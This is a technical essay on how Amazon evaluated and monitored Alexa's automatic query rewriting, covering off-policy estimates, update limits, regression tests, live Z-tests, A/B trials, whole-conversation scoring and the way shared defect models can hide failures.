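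Annotators can also miss a rewrite that breaks a working request. Changing "play la da dee" to "play lady" may look like a sensible repair to someone who does not know that Alexa already handled the original. Annotators need to see what each version would have produced to catch this. Because they judge each pair on its own, they also cannot tell how the rewrite will affect the next round of training.

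### Estimating results from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the logs of an old system to estimate how well a new one would do. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action the system could take, such as rewriting a request or leaving it alone. If the new policy would take an action more often than the old one did, its logged outcomes count for more. The simplest version is

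V = (1/n) Σ r × P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x)

where *n* is the number of logged requests, *x* is a request with its context, *a* is the action the old system took, and *r* is the *reward*, a score for how well it went. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *weight*.

Suppose the old system rewrote a certain request 20% of the time, and the new one would rewrite it 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for a recorded success and 0 otherwise.

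| Action in the log | Requests | Recorded successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 800 | 240 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 30 |
| Rewrite | 200 | 160 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | | 750 |

The old system succeeded 40% of the time, and the new one is estimated to succeed 75% of the time. Making this estimate doesn't require any user to try the new system.

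The estimate is accurate only if the recorded successes are real. Suppose that 60 of the 160 rewrites recorded as successful played the wrong song to people who let it run. The old log then overstates success by 60 in 1,000, or six percentage points. Each of these false successes has a weight of 4.5, so the estimate for the new system is 27 points too high, and its true success rate is 48%. Reweighting magnifies the reward's errors when the new system would do more of what the reward scores wrongly.

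Amazon's rewards had blind spots of this kind. They drew on models of user satisfaction such as the one in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's examples, a song request counts as satisfactory if the user listens for a minute, and the first response counts as unsatisfactory if the user interrupts it or repeats the request. A user who let a plausible but wrong song play for a minute would look much like a satisfied one.

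In *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022) used off-policy evaluation to decide whether to release new versions of Alexa's *skill router*. The router chooses which application, or *skill*, should answer a request and which interpretation to use, but it does not rewrite the request. Before each release, the system compared the estimates for each type of request with limits set by experts. If the new version failed, the release stopped and a person investigated.

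The estimates differed from live results in absolute level but correlated with them at 0.89, so they were useful for comparing versions. They correctly predicted that the fourth version in one trial would do worse than the third. Amazon released it anyway because the expected loss was within tolerance. The live results used the same kind of reward as the estimates, so the correlation shows that old logs can predict the reward but doesn't show that the reward reflects what users wanted.

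The formula also works only if the old system sometimes took each action the new one would take, a condition that *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls *full support*. Alexa's original lookup table did not meet this condition, because it rewrote every exact match. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that when the condition isn't met, the formula effectively counts the missing actions as worth nothing.

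Suppose a table always applies a rewrite that succeeds 40% of the time, while the original request would succeed 90% of the time. A new policy that leaves the request alone half the time would succeed 65% of the time, but its estimate is 0.5 × 40%, or 20%, so the improvement looks like a drop from 40% to 20%. One diagnostic that Kachuee and colleagues list would reveal the gap, because the average weight should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5. But the diagnostic cannot supply the missing results for requests left alone. Tanaka and colleagues instead propose using the natural variation in which items people click, but that requires a ranked list, and a voice assistant usually gives one answer.

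Adding a little randomness to the old system helps, but rare actions remain hard to evaluate. If the old system had rewritten only 1% of requests in the first example, each rewrite would have a weight of 90. The 1,000 requests would include about ten rewrites, and a single extra success would move the estimate by nine percentage points. Developers often cap the weights to avoid such swings, but this biases the estimate.

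Off-policy evaluation can compare a rewrite with the original if the logs contain both, so it can in principle reveal that a rewrite breaks working requests. It helps much less with the feedback loop, because the formula assumes that people will make the same requests under both systems and so cannot account for people who stop asking for things that fail.

### Limiting how much an update may change

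Errors in these estimates become more dangerous when a system searches for the policy with the highest estimate. It will tend to find policies whose estimates are too high, the regressional Goodhart effect described earlier. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, limit the damage by also requiring a new skill router to behave much like the current one. They measure the similarity, or *replication*, for a request as

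R = 1 − ½ Σ |P_new(a | x) − P_old(a | x)|

where the sum runs over all possible actions. If the old system rewrites a request 20% of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, the two probabilities each change by 0.7 and replication is 30%.

Experts set a permitted range of replication for each type of request. In one configuration, the range was 99% to 100% for shopping, home automation and notifications, 90% to 97% for music, and 80% to 95% for general knowledge. The maximum forces the system to try new choices where mistakes do less harm. During training, the system maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty for leaving the permitted range. It repeatedly uses a second batch of data to check how well the current penalties keep the model within its limits, then adjusts the penalties.

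With these limits, violations fell by 78% compared with unconstrained training, averaged over the types of request. The estimated reward fell from 89.45% to 88.41%. That is a small loss if the limits prevent serious mistakes, and part of the lost reward may not have reflected better performance in the first place.

However, the constraint measures only how much the system changes, so a 99% limit restricts repairs to existing mistakes as much as harmful changes. It also compares each version with the one before it, so ten updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change 10%. Because the penalty is averaged over many requests, training may also allow the handling of a rare request to change completely. Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that experts have to set the limits by hand, for request types that are defined arbitrarily.

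A similar limit for rewriting could restrict new rewrites of shopping requests while allowing more experiments with music requests. Fewer users would then get a rewrite that changes what they meant or introduces a new defect, although the limit would not identify either problem.

### Replaying reported failures

Averages and limits for whole types of request can miss a serious fault that affects few people. To catch such faults, Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues built a set of test requests from faults users had reported (*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, 2023). Their system, like the two before it, chooses which skill answers a request rather than rewriting the request.

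When someone reports a serious fault, engineers usually add a *hot-fix*, a handwritten rule that stops the trained model from handling the affected requests. Ahuja and colleagues kept examples from each report, about 50 in total from 10 to 15 defects. Each example records either a wrong decision that the model must not repeat or the right decision.

Before release, the new model processes every example. If it gets one wrong, two numbers determine whether to block the release: *C*, the model's certainty in its wrong decision, and *Q*, the probability that the model will handle the request instead of a hot-fix. The probability that both problems occur together is at least

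C + Q − 1

and the system blocks the release if this minimum exceeds a set threshold. With a certainty of 99% and a 5% chance of reaching the model, the minimum is 4%. If the chance of reaching the model is 90%, the minimum is 89%. The rule is deliberately lenient, to avoid blocking releases unnecessarily. When *C* and *Q* are both 60%, it uses a minimum of 20%, although the true figure could be as high as 60%.

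When a release fails the test, operators update the hot-fix so that it catches the request again. This protects users but doesn't correct the model's mistake, so Ahuja and colleagues also added the examples to the training data, giving wrong decisions the lowest possible reward and right ones the highest. One update corrected 70% of the failures on these training examples. It corrected 71.4% of the failures where the model should have avoided a wrong decision and 66.6% of those where it should have reproduced a right one. These percentages are consistent with as few as ten failures, with five of seven and two of three corrected. If there were only ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 35% to 93%.

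The retrained model correctly handled every example held back from training. But each reported defect contributed examples to both the training set and the test set, so the test covers new examples of reported defects and not unreported ones. Because only a third of about 50 examples were held back, even a perfect result is weak evidence about rare errors.

A set like this is very good at catching known failures when they return. It could do the same for rewriting if developers stored requests that the system must leave alone and rewrites it must never make again. It cannot represent people who gave up without reporting a problem, or who never noticed that they got the wrong thing. The examples can also go out of date, since a rule against a rewrite may become wrong when the music catalogue or another component changes. Ahuja and colleagues found it difficult to decide when to retire them.

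### Predicting which rewrites will do harm

Ideally, a check would catch a harmful rewrite before any user received it. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested how feasible this is in document search. A language model rewrote each query to make it clearer and add context, and a search system then looked for relevant documents, once with the original query and once with the rewrite. Because the datasets specify which documents are relevant, Kotte could compare the two results for the same query, which is impossible with a live request to Alexa.

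On FiQA, a set of 648 financial questions, rewriting made the results worse for 35.3% of them. In a question about whether stock could be moved into a type of retirement account, the model changed "transfer" to "rollover", and the search no longer found the relevant document, which used "transfer". It also added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance. Rewriting helped on a set of COVID-19 questions, partly by replacing early names for the virus with the standard one, though that set had only 50 questions. On a set of scientific claims, it made no significant difference overall.

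Kotte then trained a predictor of harm on the financial questions, using the share of new words in the rewrite, the change in length, and the change in how many of the query's words appeared in the relevant documents. The last signal would not be available in practice, because computing it requires knowing in advance which documents are relevant. Even with this signal, the predictor reached an AUC of only 0.593. Given one harmful and one harmless rewrite, it would give the harmful one the higher risk score 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

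At the chosen threshold, the predictor caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of its warnings were right, so it must have flagged nearly four in five queries. A system that kept the original query after each warning scored 0.499 on a measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 1. Never rewriting scored 0.500, and always rewriting scored 0.448. Choosing perfectly when to rewrite would have raised the score only to 0.530, so there was little to gain from rewriting these questions.

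Whether rewriting helps also depends on the underlying search system. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting by a language model helped weaker search models but consistently made the best one worse. A better system already handles more queries well, so rewriting has fewer failures to fix and can spoil more good results.

The 35.3% figure should not be applied to voice assistants, because Kotte's questions were typed and mostly well formed, while spoken requests contain transcription errors that a rewrite can repair. Kotte expects rewriting to help most with such messy queries but did not test them. Alexa's lookup table also used wordings that had worked for other users, whereas Kotte's model generated its rewrites from the query alone. The difficulty of predicting harm is more likely to apply to voice assistants. Amazon's models,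 which predicted friction from features of a request and its rewrite, did only slightly better, at 62%, though on a different task.

More direct evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct transcripts with or without access to the audio. When it corrected its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the correct ones, depending on the dataset, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio. In one medical example, the text-only version changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

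An assistant that rewrites the output of a separate speech recogniser is closer to the study's other test. In that test, correction from text alone damaged 4% to 18% of the correct transcripts, and correction with audio damaged 3% to 7%. Some of these changes affected only spelling, and the instructions also differed between the two versions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. Voxtral, another model, rarely changed anything from text alone, and adding audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did.

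When Gemini corrected its own transcripts of audiobook readings using only the text, it damaged 16% of the correct ones, yet the total error rate did not measurably rise because the model repaired other errors. To see such damage, developers have to count it separately from the repairs, on a test set that includes requests the assistant already handles correctly, as Chen and colleagues' test set did.

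## Monitoring and experiments on live traffic

Some harmful rewrites pass every check before release because the harm appears only when many people use them or when the music catalogue changes. Amazon therefore kept testing individual rewrites after launch, which can reveal requests that rewriting has broken. It also ran trials of the whole rewriting system, which can show whether users are better off on average. Both kinds of test relied mainly on a defect model to count failures, so one can only partly confirm the other.

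### Testing a rewrite against the original

The Markov chain proposed new rewrites once a day. Ponnusamy and colleagues considered this too slow to keep up with changes in content and in Alexa's other components, so a second program reviewed all the rewrites every four hours. They chose that interval to balance reacting quickly against collecting enough new data and leaving time for the calculation. The program compared a request's friction rate with and without the rewrite, and removed the rewrite if the rate was significantly higher with it.

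The simplest comparison was a *Z-test* for two proportions. Suppose that the original request led to friction in a share *m₀* of *n₀* uses, and the rewrite in a share *m₁* of *n₁* uses. If *m* is the share for all the uses combined, then

z = (m₁ − m₀) / √(m(1 − m)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

A large positive *z* means the rewrite does worse than chance would easily explain. At the 0.01 level that Amazon used, the program removes a rewrite if *z* is above about 2.33. A rewrite that makes no difference has a 1% chance of exceeding this value in a single test.

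Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate the test with the rewrite from "play walk hard by dewey cox" to "play walk hard". The original led to friction in six of eight uses and the rewrite in eight of 24, which gives a *z* of about −2.06. This shows no sign of harm, so the rewrite stays. They also mistakenly call the improvement statistically significant at the 0.01 level. If the rewrite made no difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be about 0.02, or 0.05 by an exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better.

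The data therefore show neither harm nor benefit from the rewrite when both are tested equally strictly. Amazon's rule keeps a rewrite until the data show that it does harm, so users get it when the evidence is unclear. Requiring evidence of benefit instead would protect more requests that already work, but it would discard many useful rewrites that few people trigger. Amazon's rule is easier to defend for songs than for alarms or payments.

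Proving that a rewrite does harm can take a lot of data. Suppose a rewrite raises friction from 30% to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting this at the 0.01 significance level requires about 450 uses of the original and 450 of the rewrite. By then the rewrite has caused about 45 additional failures. If people make the request 100 times a week and the system rewrites half of them, collecting the data takes nine weeks. If the system leaves only 2% unrewritten, the test requires about 12,000 requests, which take more than two years to collect. The test is much faster when the harm is obvious. If friction rises from 10% to 70%, about a dozen uses of each version are enough.

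Running the test every four hours also increases the risk of removing a good rewrite. The 1% error rate applies to a single test, but a rewrite tested hundreds of times has many chances to fail through bad luck. Once removed, it produces no new results that could correct the mistake.

### Sharing evidence between similar rewrites

Many rewrites will never reach hundreds of uses. In one of Ponnusamy and colleagues' examples, "play a. b. c." led to friction in 79% of about 100 uses. Rewriting it to "play the song a. b. c." reduced this to 32.3% over about 3,000 uses. Users had triggered another rewrite, "play the a. b. c. song", only once, without friction. One use is very weak evidence, but Alexa interprets both rewrites as requests for the same song, so results for one are good evidence about the other.

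Two statistical models use this. One predicts the friction rate of a request as the user said it, and the other predicts the rate for a request and its rewrite together. Their inputs include the domain, the intent, the named items and the catalogue entries that Alexa matched to those names. A new rewrite gets the same prediction as an older one with the same inputs. Each prediction has a standard error, so the program can run the Z-test on the predictions, this time at the 0.05 level. Of four rewrites that Ponnusamy and colleagues tested this way, only the change from "play happier by d. j. marshmello" to "play happier" did badly enough to be removed.

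For other rewrites, the predictions are too uncertain to show which version is better. Adding "by flatbush zombies" to "play big shrimp" changed the predicted friction from 15.3% (standard error 1.49 percentage points) to 17.1% (6.87). A cautious policy would treat this as a tie and leave the rewrite in place. An exploratory policy would compare optimistic estimates, one standard error below each prediction. The rewrite then scores 10.2% and the original 13.8%, so the system would try the rewrite to learn more about it. Ponnusamy and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile even if the rewrite turns out to be bad, because the results improve the predictions for similar rewrites.

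### How many bad rewrites the system caught

Annotators checked 152 randomly chosen rewrites that the models had selected for removal and agreed that 113 were bad, a precision of 74.3% (95% confidence interval about 67% to 81%). Recall was much lower. Of the bad rewrites in a separate random sample, which made up about 6.4% of all distinct rewrites, the system removed about 12.9%.

These figures imply that 64 of every 1,000 distinct rewrites are bad, and that the system removes about eight of them along with about three good ones. The share of bad rewrites falls from 6.4% to about 5.7%. The random sample contained only about 59 bad rewrites, so if the recall estimate comes from that sample alone, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 24%.

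The system probably protected more users than its recall suggests, because only popular rewrites produce enough data for a test. Even so, most of the distinct bad rewrites stayed in use, and the designers had relied on this program to catch rewrites that, like the Carter one, changed what the user had asked for.

### When the guardrail uses the same judge

A *guardrail* is a check that blocks or removes a change when a chosen measure shows harm. It adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system that selected the change. Amazon's two systems for judging changes were at least different in 2021, but by 2022 a defect model also labelled the logs that the chain learned from.

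Suppose there are 100 bad rewrites. A defect model can detect the failures that 70 of them cause, but the failures from the other 30 don't show up in the log. An optimiser that uses this model rejects 60 of the 70 and releases the remaining 40. A guardrail that uses the same model can then catch at most ten of those 40. An independent check that catches half of all bad rewrites, whatever their type, would catch 20. One reason for the low recall may therefore be that the optimiser and the guardrail miss the same failures, though a lack of data on rare rewrites would have the same effect.

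More data cannot solve this problem. In the earlier example, where the defect model overrated a rewrite that plays plausible but wrong songs, the Z-test would give a *z* of about −3.8 after 1,000 uses of each version, which is strong evidence for the worse option.

Kachuee and colleagues also judged Alexa's skill router by its training reward, in a live trial with about six million customers. Each weekly result was an average over about 40 million requests, so sampling error was tiny. But any failure that the reward counted as a success would improve both the training score and the trial result.

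The best reply to this criticism is that Amazon had other evidence. Ponnusamy and colleagues sent a sample of Alexa's traffic to annotators every week and compared their judgements with the live measures. Ahuja and colleagues collected faults that customers reported, because such faults often affect a narrow group of requests for which reward metrics are "not very reliable". Return visits also provide evidence, since a disappointed user may come back less often without complaining.

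Annotators' labels, the defect model, complaints and return visits are only partly independent checks. The defect model learned from the annotators' labels, so it cannot detect a failure that annotators cannot recognise. Users complain only when they notice a fault and decide to report it, and return visits change slowly and for many reasons. Even so, a harmful rewrite is less likely to pass all of these checks than to pass two that use the same model.

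Developers of newer systems often use a language model to judge results instead of inferring success from user behaviour. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026) describes this approach for video search on Alexa+. A user who asks for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" probably wants *Jurassic World Rebirth*, but exact matching can return a different real film with high confidence. Customers rarely click when they search by voice, so clicks do not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes also have little effect on the average success rate across all traffic. If these requests were 1% of the total, a drop in their success rate from 70% to 50% would lower the average by only 0.2 percentage points.

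Mehta and colleagues used test sets with a deliberately large share of requests that look easy but often fail. On these, the full system scored 0.70 for search quality, compared with 0.51 for a version built for speed. They also compared the language model's judgments with those of three experts on 281 requests. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 to 0.95 between the model and each expert, and 0.83 to 0.88 among the experts.

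That is good evidence that the model can replace these experts for this task, but the model and the experts could still make the same mistakes about what a user wanted. The result also may not hold for other tasks. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes an assistant for shopping with images, compared a language model's preferences with people's on four aspects of quality. With ties excluded, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.62 but ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 across the aspects.

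### Amazon's first live trial

In its two-week A/B test, Amazon found that measured defects fell by more than 30% (p < 0.001). This reduction appears to apply only to requests for which the system had a rewrite. For example, if one request in 20 had a rewrite, and rewriting reduced friction on those requests from 50% to 35%, friction over all requests would fall by 0.75 percentage points.

Random assignment does not show how much of the fall came from failures that the defect model could no longer detect. The two-week trial could also have missed a reversal like the one in the degraded-search experiment, where users searched more for about a week before they began to search less.

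In 2021, Ponnusamy and colleagues reported that the 30% difference had persisted in weekly monitoring. The system had by then been in use for more than 15 months, so a novelty effect is unlikely. However, they do not say whether the unrewritten requests in this later comparison were still a random sample. If they were instead requests for which the system had found no rewrite, the comparison would be between different kinds of request. The 2022 trial of the self-aware model, which found a similar reduction, also depended on a defect model.

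Three months after the launch, the team also counted the distinct rewrites that had significantly less friction than the original (wins) or significantly more (losses), using a Z-test at the 0.01 level. It found 11.8 wins for each loss, close to the ratio of 12.0 that annotators had found before release. The agreement is encouraging because annotators and the defect model judge differently, but the ratio leaves out a lot.

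The main problem with the win-to-loss ratio is that it leaves out every rewrite whose result was not significant. With 1,000 rewrites, the ratio is 11.8 if there are 118 wins, ten losses and 872 undecided cases, and also if there are 590 wins, 50 losses and 360 undecided cases. It also counts a rewrite that people trigger ten times a week the same as one they trigger 10,000 times, and a small change in friction the same as a large one. A system with many wins on rare requests and a few losses on popular ones could therefore do more harm than good. The A/B test makes this unlikely for Alexa as a whole, at least for failures that the defect model could detect.

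The removal program may have improved the ratio of wins to losses too. It deleted bad rewrites using the same test at the same significance level, so if the team counted only rewrites still in use, the program would already have removed most of the losses from the count. Wins are also easier to detect than losses when the original request usually fails. If friction starts at 80%, a rewrite can lower it by up to 80 points but raise it by at most 20. But some of the losses may have been due to chance. Among 1,000 rewrites that made no difference, the test would find about ten wins and ten losses.

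### One new interaction for every two corrections

In a separate nine-week randomised trial, Ponnusamy and colleagues found one new interaction with Alexa for every two corrections the system made (p < 0.01). They interpret this as greater engagement, with people using Alexa more because it worked better. But people also use an assistant more when they have to repeat themselves. The bug that ruined Bing's search results made people search more, and Dmitriev and Wu found that more queries per user was usually a bad sign.

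Judging by a rough calculation, repeated attempts are unlikely to explain most of the increase at Alexa. Suppose that 60% of failures used to lead to a rephrase, so that 100 corrections would remove 60 rephrases. The trial found 50 additional interactions overall, so there must have been 110 new ones. If there was one harmful rewrite for every 12 helpful ones, 100 corrections would come with about eight harmful rewrites. Each of these would have to cause about 13 further attempts, and few people would try that many times. The calculation is rough because the 12-to-one ratio counts distinct rewrites, not how often people triggered them, and because the article does not define an interaction.

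That leaves at least two explanations. People may have returned to Alexa more often, as the researchers suggest, or the successful request may have made further commands possible. Someone whose music starts playing may say "louder", "next" or "stop", which they would have no reason to say after an apology. These follow-up commands show that the first request did something, but not that the person now relies on Alexa more. "Stop" could even mean that the wrong song was playing.

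The article reports only the total number of additional requests, but their timing and content would help separate these explanations. Repeated attempts should come within a minute or two and resemble the first request. Follow-up commands should come in the same session but ask for something else. If people had come to rely on Alexa more, many of the additional requests should come on later days and include the kind of task that used to fail.

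Public statements about Alexa+ raise the same question. According to Amazon (2026), customers interact with it "more than twice as much" overall. In Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*, published a month after the US launch, Amazon director Moz Thomas said that interactions were still growing when the novelty would normally have worn off. He took this as a sign that the assistant was useful. Continued growth is better evidence of that than a high count in the first week, since people who keep failing tend to give up, and tripled purchases are stronger evidence than either.

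But these results don't come from a randomised trial. The first customers to use Alexa+ had asked for access, and a conversation with a language model can take several turns where the old Alexa needed one command. An average per user can also rise because dissatisfied people leave. If 1,000 people each make ten requests a day, then 300 leave and the other 700 increase to 14, the average rises by 40% while total requests fall by 2%.

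A stronger approach is to report usage alongside other measures from the same randomised trial. *AGR* (2026) reports a trial of a product-search system in which the new and old versions each served 10% of users for seven days. The reformulation rate fell by 0.69%, the share of searches with highly relevant top results rose by 0.205%, and the share of users who searched rose by 0.06%. If people had reformulated less because they had given up, relevance would probably not have improved and fewer people would have searched. A week is too short to rule out discouragement that develops slowly, but the three results together are much better evidence of improvement than the fall in reformulation alone.

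### Scoring whole conversations

Most of these trials counted defects one turn at a time. A better assistant can do worse by this measure if it asks useful questions or quickly corrects its own mistakes. Averaging the turns can also hide a failure that ruins an otherwise good conversation. In an invented example from *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a user asks where a package is, asks what is in it, and then asks for a notification when it arrives. The assistant fails to answer the second question. A turn-by-turn model gives the three responses defect scores of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. Their average is 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5, so the conversation counts as good.

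The researchers trained another model on 2,855 conversations that annotators had rated as a whole. On a test set of 714 conversations, its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best method of combining turn scores and 0.66 for a simple average. They also measured how often each method would give a bad conversation a higher defect score than a good one. For conversations of up to three turns, the new model did so 79% of the time and the best combination of turn scores 76%. For conversations of seven turns or more, the figures were 84% and 69%, though there were only 30 of these. The new model's advantage is likely to matter more for assistants that hold longer conversations.

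Neither method reliably separated a rephrase from a refinement. In another invented example, a user asks how much milk costs, gets a price and then asks about organic milk. Both answers are good, but the turn-by-turn model gave the first a defect score of 0.90, apparently because the next request was similar. The new model, which takes the turn-by-turn model's output as an input, also classed the conversation as bad. Scoring whole conversations does not correct this bias if the score depends on a model that has it.

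A single score for a conversation also does not show what went wrong. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) reports that satisfaction with a whole session was harder for language models to estimate than satisfaction with one turn, partly because one score combines several effects. Developers can use the conversation score to decide whether a change helped, and the turn scores to find the faults.

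### Whom to leave out, and for how long

A holdout can randomly select either requests or people. Selecting requests is best for judging a particular rewrite, because the original and the rewrite are tested on the same kinds of user. But if the system leaves only 2% of requests alone, everyone still experiences rewriting most of the time, so the holdout cannot show whether rewriting gradually changes what people ask for. Measuring that requires turning off rewriting for the same people for months. Since people in a household often share a speaker, it makes sense to assign whole households.

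A lasting holdout can be small if the outcome it measures is common. Suppose 60% of people with rewriting return to a certain kind of task within four weeks, compared with 58% of those without it. If millions of people have rewriting, a holdout of just under 5,000, a tiny share of Alexa's users, has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting a separate result for each language or accent takes about that many people from each group, so the holdout should include a larger share of the smaller groups.

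Before the trial begins, developers can check that the groups are comparable by giving both the same system. *AGR* reports a seven-day A/A test of this kind before its A/B test. A difference between the groups during the A/A test points to a fault in the assignment or the measurement.

A trial that compares two learning systems can also make the worse one look better if both learn from the same logs, as Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Suppose one rewriter tests alternatives on some requests, which lowers its success rate from 80% to 79%, and another never experiments. In a trial with shared data, the second learns from the first one's experiments, so it scores 80% and appears to win. If Amazon released it to everyone, no experiments would show which rewrites had become outdated, and its success rate might drop to 74%.

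Li and colleagues find that this reversal occurs when the worse system experiments too little. If it is worse because it experiments too much, the trial still ranks the two correctly. As a simple check, they propose gradually giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If overall results get worse as its share increases, the trial has probably picked the wrong system.

The most direct solution is to keep the data separate. Kachuee and colleagues mostly did this in their trial of the skill router. They trained the first new version on logs from the old system and each later version only on data from customers who had received the new system. However, each system then has less data to learn from, and the company has to maintain two sets of models. Developers could instead alternate all users between the two systems, but then a change in the season or a delayed reaction to the earlier system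 could affect the comparison.

### A workable set of measures

Each measure in the table helps with a different part of the earlier formula, M = dnr + (1 − d)f. Here *d* is the rate of defects, *n* is the rate at which users notice them, *r* is the rate at which users then retry, and *f* is the rate of apparent rephrases after good answers.

| Measure | What developers count | What it watches |
|---|---|---|
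| Rephrase rate | Requests that users follow with a detected rephrase | *M*, the total |
| Bad abandonment | Failures that users notice but do not retry | *dn*(1 − *r*), which rises when users get discouraged |
| Annotated success | Sampled requests that gave users what they wanted, and rephrases after them | 1 − *d* and *f* |
| Return to the same kind of task | People who, for example, send another voice message within four weeks | Changes in which requests make up *d*, and failures that users discover later |
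| Results by user group | All of the above for each language, accent or other relevant group | Differences in *d*, *n* and *r* that an average hides |
| Lasting holdout | All of the above for people without rewrites | How much rewriting changed each term |

The next table applies the first three to the hypothetical changes used earlier to show how a rephrase rate can mislead.

| | Rephrase rate | Bad abandonment | Annotated failures |
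|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.4% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Real fix | 11.6% | 3.0% | 15% |
| Discouraged users | 12.0% | 7.9% | 22% |
| Concealed errors | 11.4% | 3.0% | 22% |

The rephrase rate falls in all three cases. Bad abandonment reveals the discouraged users, but only the annotations separate the real fix from the concealed errors. With all three measures, developers can also calculate the hidden terms. In the last row, if annotators find that *f* is 3%, about 9.1% of all requests were defects that led to a rephrase. Adding the 3.0% that users noticed and abandoned brings the noticed defects to 12.1%. Dividing by the 22% of requests that failed gives an *n* of 0.55, so users missed nearly half of the failures.

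Annotation is the most important and most expensive of these measures. About 480 labelled requests from each version are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 15% from one of 22%, but distinguishing 20% from 22% takes about 6,500. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) describes a trial of a dialogue system in which expert annotators saw up to ten turns before and after each request and found dissatisfied users in 310 of 1,000 sessions. The sampling error on that share is about three percentage points either way. With 1,000 sessions for each of two versions, developers could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

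They can save a lot of this effort by labelling only requests that the two versions treat differently. If rewriting affects one request in 20 and adds two percentage points to the overall failure rate, it adds 40 points among the requests it affects. A few dozen labels from each version could then be enough to detect the harm. For a fair comparison, the system has to record which holdout requests it would have rewritten.

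Annotators should judge whether the request succeeded, using the recording if privacy rules allow it, and not just whether the user sounded annoyed. In the 2023 study of whole conversations, annotators' overall rating correlated at 0.86 with whether the user had completed the goal, but at only 0.45 with the user's apparent mood.

Return visits have to be measured separately for each kind of task, because people who stop using an assistant for difficult requests may keep using it for timers and music. The measurement period should also be the same for everyone, because someone who first appears on the sixth day of a seven-day trial has little chance to come back before it ends. *SkillChain* addresses this by reporting returns both within the experiment and over a full seven days for each user.

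Developers can test measures before relying on them, as Dmitriev and Wu did with more than 100 past Bing experiments. A voice-assistant team could test its measures on past changes that concealed errors or discouraged users. At Bing, changing how long a user had to stay on a page for a click to count as a success made little difference. But measuring the time to the first click that kept a user away for at least 30 seconds, instead of to any first click, tripled the agreement with the labels. By analogy, a voice-assistant team may gain more from a better definition of success than from adjusting the 45-second limit for rephrases.
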